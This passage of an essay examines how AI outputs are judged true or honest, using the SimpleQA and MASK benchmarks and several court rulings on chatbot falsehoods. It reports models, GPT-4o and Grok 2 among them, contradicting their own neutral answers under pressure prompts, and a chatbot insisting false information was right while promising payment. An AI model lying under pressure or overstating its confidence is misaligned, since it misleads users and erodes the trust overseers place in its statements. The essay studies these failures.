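No step involves what the model believes. "Wout Weghorst" would be correct even if the program had produced the name by luck. Under the rules, what an answer says about the model's state of mind doesn't count either. If an answer names Weghorst and adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure", it is incorrect, because the hedge does not remove the contradiction. "I don't know the answer to that question" is graded "not attempted", and nobody checks whether the model knew.

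The grades measure agreement with a reference answer, which can differ from the truth. If an answer adds the minutes in which Weghorst scored, the reference contains nothing to compare them with, so a wrong minute would go unnoticed. Some references are also faulty. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, looked into the mismatches, and estimated that about 3% of the items had problems. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a true answer about the year could count as incorrect. The researchers also read 300 of the grader's decisions and disagreed with only two.

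GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined to answer only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right (28.9%) but declined 35%. Both are 2024 models that their developers have since replaced. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a similar test called PreciseWikiQA, describes results like these as overconfidence, where models answer wrongly when unsure instead of abstaining. The grades alone cannot show that a model was unsure. Wei and colleagues tested confidence separately by asking models to attach a percentage to each answer, and the percentages were consistently too high. They also asked a model the same question 100 times, and found that the most frequent answer was more likely to be right the more often it came up. Like Ana's check on answers marked "90% sure", neither test depends on whether a model is ever sure of anything.

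### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, distinguishes a truthful system, which avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which avoids stating what it does not believe. This distinction explains why SimpleQA can grade answers without attributing belief to the model.

Whether an answer is true doesn't determine whether it is honest. Ana's chatbot gave a false time for the last train, but its answer was honest if the chatbot believed it. If it had believed that the train left at 21:50 and output "21:30" to get her to the station early, the answer would have been true but dishonest. SimpleQA tests for truthfulness, so grading its answers requires only the facts, while a test of honesty also has to establish what the model believes.

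Evans and colleagues also discuss "negligent falsehoods", which are, roughly, false statements that a system should have been able to avoid. This standard is stricter on some errors than on others, but it depends on what the system could have got right, not on whether it was sincere.

Developers have often blurred the distinction between honesty and accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, point out that Anthropic's 2023 evaluations defined honesty as giving accurate and factual information. By that standard, a model becomes more honest by learning more facts. Ren and colleagues wanted a test that gives low scores to models that lie, however many facts they have learned.

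### How MASK decides what a model believes

MASK contains 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", which describes a realistic situation in which a false statement would be useful. For instance, the prompt might ask for a press statement on behalf of someone who would benefit from a lower figure.
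2. They ask the same model about the proposition three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions they add two questions about related details. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. If not, the model has "no belief" on the matter.
3. An LLM works out what position each output takes on the proposition, and ordinary software compares the results.

The model lied, on this definition, if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. The researchers mark evasive answers separately. Comparing the belief with the facts gives a second score, for accuracy. In the poverty example there are four possibilities, and the last column shows how a test like SimpleQA would grade the statement made under pressure:

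| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | MASK | Accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Correct |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Incorrect |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Incorrect |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Correct |

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, the newest from February 2025. These are some of the results:

| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Accuracy |
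|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but also lied more (0.60). When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied at least once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose to 42.1%. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (December 2025) still uses the benchmark and repeats the finding that leading models readily lie under pressure. The percentages are from early 2025 and don't show how often the models people use at the end of 2026 lie.

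The tiny Llama model had the lowest rate of lying in the study, but this is little evidence that it was honest. In 73% of cases it either evaded the question or gave neutral answers too inconsistent to count as a belief, and a model without a belief cannot contradict it. Ren and colleagues recalculated the scores without the cases of "no belief". The link between computing power and lying became weaker, and on the ten-run measure it disappeared. The headline claim about larger models therefore depends heavily on how one treats a model that has no stable answer. Grading an answer such as "Virgil van Dijk" as true or false does not raise this problem.

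### Whether quasi-belief is enough

Ren and colleagues accept that a model with no beliefs cannot lie in the ordinary sense. They think there is growing evidence that LLMs have beliefs, but their test can be used before that question is settled. It measures a pattern of consistent answers, which is close to what Chalmers calls quasi-belief.

A test of quasi-belief is enough for many purposes. A bank that plans to use a chatbot can learn from such a test whether the chatbot will give customers one figure and auditors another. An assurance that the chatbot has no real beliefs would not make the bank any safer.

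But up to five answers are weak evidence even for quasi-belief, and we need a reason to think the neutral answers are the ones that reveal it. We suppose that pressure gives a person a motive to depart from what she thinks, but one could say that a model has one quasi-belief in a neutral conversation and another when it writes as a press officer. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding prompts that offered apparent new evidence, which might have changed a belief instead of putting pressure on it. They also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to take it out of its role, and its replies about whether it had lied agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. We can't treat these replies as a confession, just as we can't treat a trained disclaimer about having no beliefs as a discovery. But they do show that GPT-4o tended to return to its neutral answer once the pressure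 was off, which is some reason to treat that answer as the more stable one.

For one category of examples, the researchers don't ask the neutral questions. They give the model the relevant facts in its instructions, along with encouragement to tell the user something else, and then assume that the model believes those facts.

MASK relies entirely on the design of its prompts to establish an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which false text could plausibly deceive somebody, and did not check for intent in each case. This works best when the model answers a user directly, but some of the prompts ask for text that someone else will publish. A speechwriter who puts a false figure in a minister's speech has done something wrong, but most people would say that the minister told the lie.

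A researcher can report nearly all of MASK's findings without attributing belief to the model. In 44.5% of the examples, excluding those in which its instructions supplied the facts, GPT-4o output one answer when asked neutrally and a conflicting one under pressure. That result is useful and worrying, but to call it dishonesty, the researcher has to attribute to the model at least a quasi-belief and something like an aim.

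### A reader who was not taken in

Courts have had to interpret outputs in suits for damages. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The output falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

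According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Georgia law required Walters to show that readers could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about him. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. According to a commentary from AEI, ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open his link to the court document and had no information about the period in question. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. Goldman adds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that within 90 minutes Riehl knew it had done so here.

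The judge asked whether a reader would take the output's words as a report of fact, not whether they had meaning. Everyone involved took the output to say that Walters faced an accusation of embezzlement. In its own brief, available through Law360, OpenAI relies on Riehl's written remark that the output was completely false. Like Guinzburg, Riehl had to understand the words to reject them.

The reader's state of mind mattered on this point. OpenAI's also mattered, because Walters had to show that the company was at fault, but the court did not need to determine what ChatGPT thought of him. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. The judge looked at the company's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users, and found neither malice nor negligence.

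The case is a weak precedent because Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and the only person who had read the output did not believe it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts can keep assuming readers are this wary as people come to trust chatbots more. The ruling might have been different if the same sentence had reached a reader who had seen no warnings, even though its truth condition would have been the same.

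### Companies that answered for their chatbots

Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada customer, had no such reason to be wary. Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the output, anyone who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid the full fare, applied for the reduced rate after the trip, and learned that the airline did not allow this.

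In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found a sentence from Air Canada's chatbot misleading. The sentence was literally a request, which can't be true or false. But inviting people who had already travelled to apply would be pointless unless they were eligible, and the tribunal took the sentence to convey that they were. It did not look for an intention behind the words. Nor did it know what kind of program had produced them, because Air Canada provided no information about that, and the chatbot may not have been an LLM.

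Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care and whether the customer reasonably relied on what it said. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website over another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

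A German appeal court took a similar view on 12 May 2026, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the two decisions as signs of a trend. The German case concerned the chatbot of a cosmetic clinic whose directors appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In one answer, the chatbot output that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was. In others, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

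The clinic argued that no human decision lay behind the individual answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm accepted that this might be true but held that it made no difference. The clinic had decided to use the chatbot and could control it. After the complaint, it had quickly added an instruction and a filter to suppress the German word for a medical specialist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment.

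The court interpreted the answers as an averagely informed and attentive patient would understand them. Such a patient takes a specialist to be a doctor who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination. The court therefore found even the invented titles misleading, because patients would think that the doctors had trained as plastic surgeons. It also rejected the argument that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, because it thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It did not decide what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not yet final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed.

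### An opinion that nobody had formed

Sixteen days after the Hamm decision, a Munich court ruled on the AI-generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. A search for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" had produced a summary that described the publisher as "known for dubious business practices" (as translated in TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*) and linked it to companies with which it had no ties.

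LG München I (2026), the regional court that heard the case, began with a rule from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. A statement's meaning depends on how an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand the words in their context, not on what the speaker privately intended or how the person it concerns takes it. The judges could apply this rule unchanged to Google's summary. They treated the summary as Google's own statement because it went beyond the content of the pages it linked to.

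The judges also distinguished what the text said from what readers might conclude from it. The publisher asked them to ban the claim that it sold subscriptions in a disreputable way. They refused because that claim appeared in neither summary and was at most a conclusion readers might draw.

German law then requires a distinction between facts and opinions. The alleged ties to other companies were a matter of fact, which evidence could settle, and Google had no evidence. The judges classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion. They described opinions as marked by the speaker's own relation to what she says, and the freedom to express them is strongly protected. But the summary came from an algorithm and did not express a conviction that any person had reached. The judges still called the remark an opinion because of its wording. They gave Google's interest in expressing it less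 weight, partly because it did not express a person's conviction and partly because it rested on false claims of fact. This compromise is workable in a preliminary injunction, but it does not solve the puzzle about ChatGPT's "a stunning piece".

### A promise that bound nobody

In China a user called Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the reply contained a firm assertion that the information was right, a promise of 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued, and the court dismissed his claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

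No one disputed what the words meant, including the sum. The court held that they were not a binding declaration of anyone's will, because an AI system has no legal status to make one, the company had not used the chatbot to convey an intention to pay, and Liang could not reasonably rely on such an output as the company's commitment.

Air Canada's chatbot had also led Moffatt to expect money, but his case concerned a false description of the airline's policy, and a company can mislead a customer through carelessness. A promise, by contrast, commits someone only if it expresses, or reasonably appears to express, that person's decision to be bound. The setting also mattered, because an airline's website is a natural place to learn about its fares, whereas a general-purpose chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan should make anybody suspicious.

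### What the verdicts take for granted

These cases and tests show that people can agree on the truth conditions of outputs well enough to rank models and award damages without first agreeing on whether a model believes anything. They do not explain why the words have those truth conditions.

SimpleQA was designed to exclude any question that people might read in two ways, which partly explains why the grader and the researchers agreed almost perfectly. Their agreement is evidence about sentences that are easy to judge. A test built from answers like the one about Company A and Company B would produce more disputes.

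The courts borrowed their rules from cases about human speakers, where it is fair to ignore what a speaker privately intended, partly because she could have chosen her words more carefully. An LLM may have no private intention to ignore. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that judges treat outputs as meaningful because someone has to answer for the harm the outputs cause, much as the law treats a company as a person when that is convenient. Nothing in the rulings refutes this. Judges have to decide cases whether or not philosophers have agreed on a theory of meaning, and in each of these cases a company could be held responsible if the claim succeeded.
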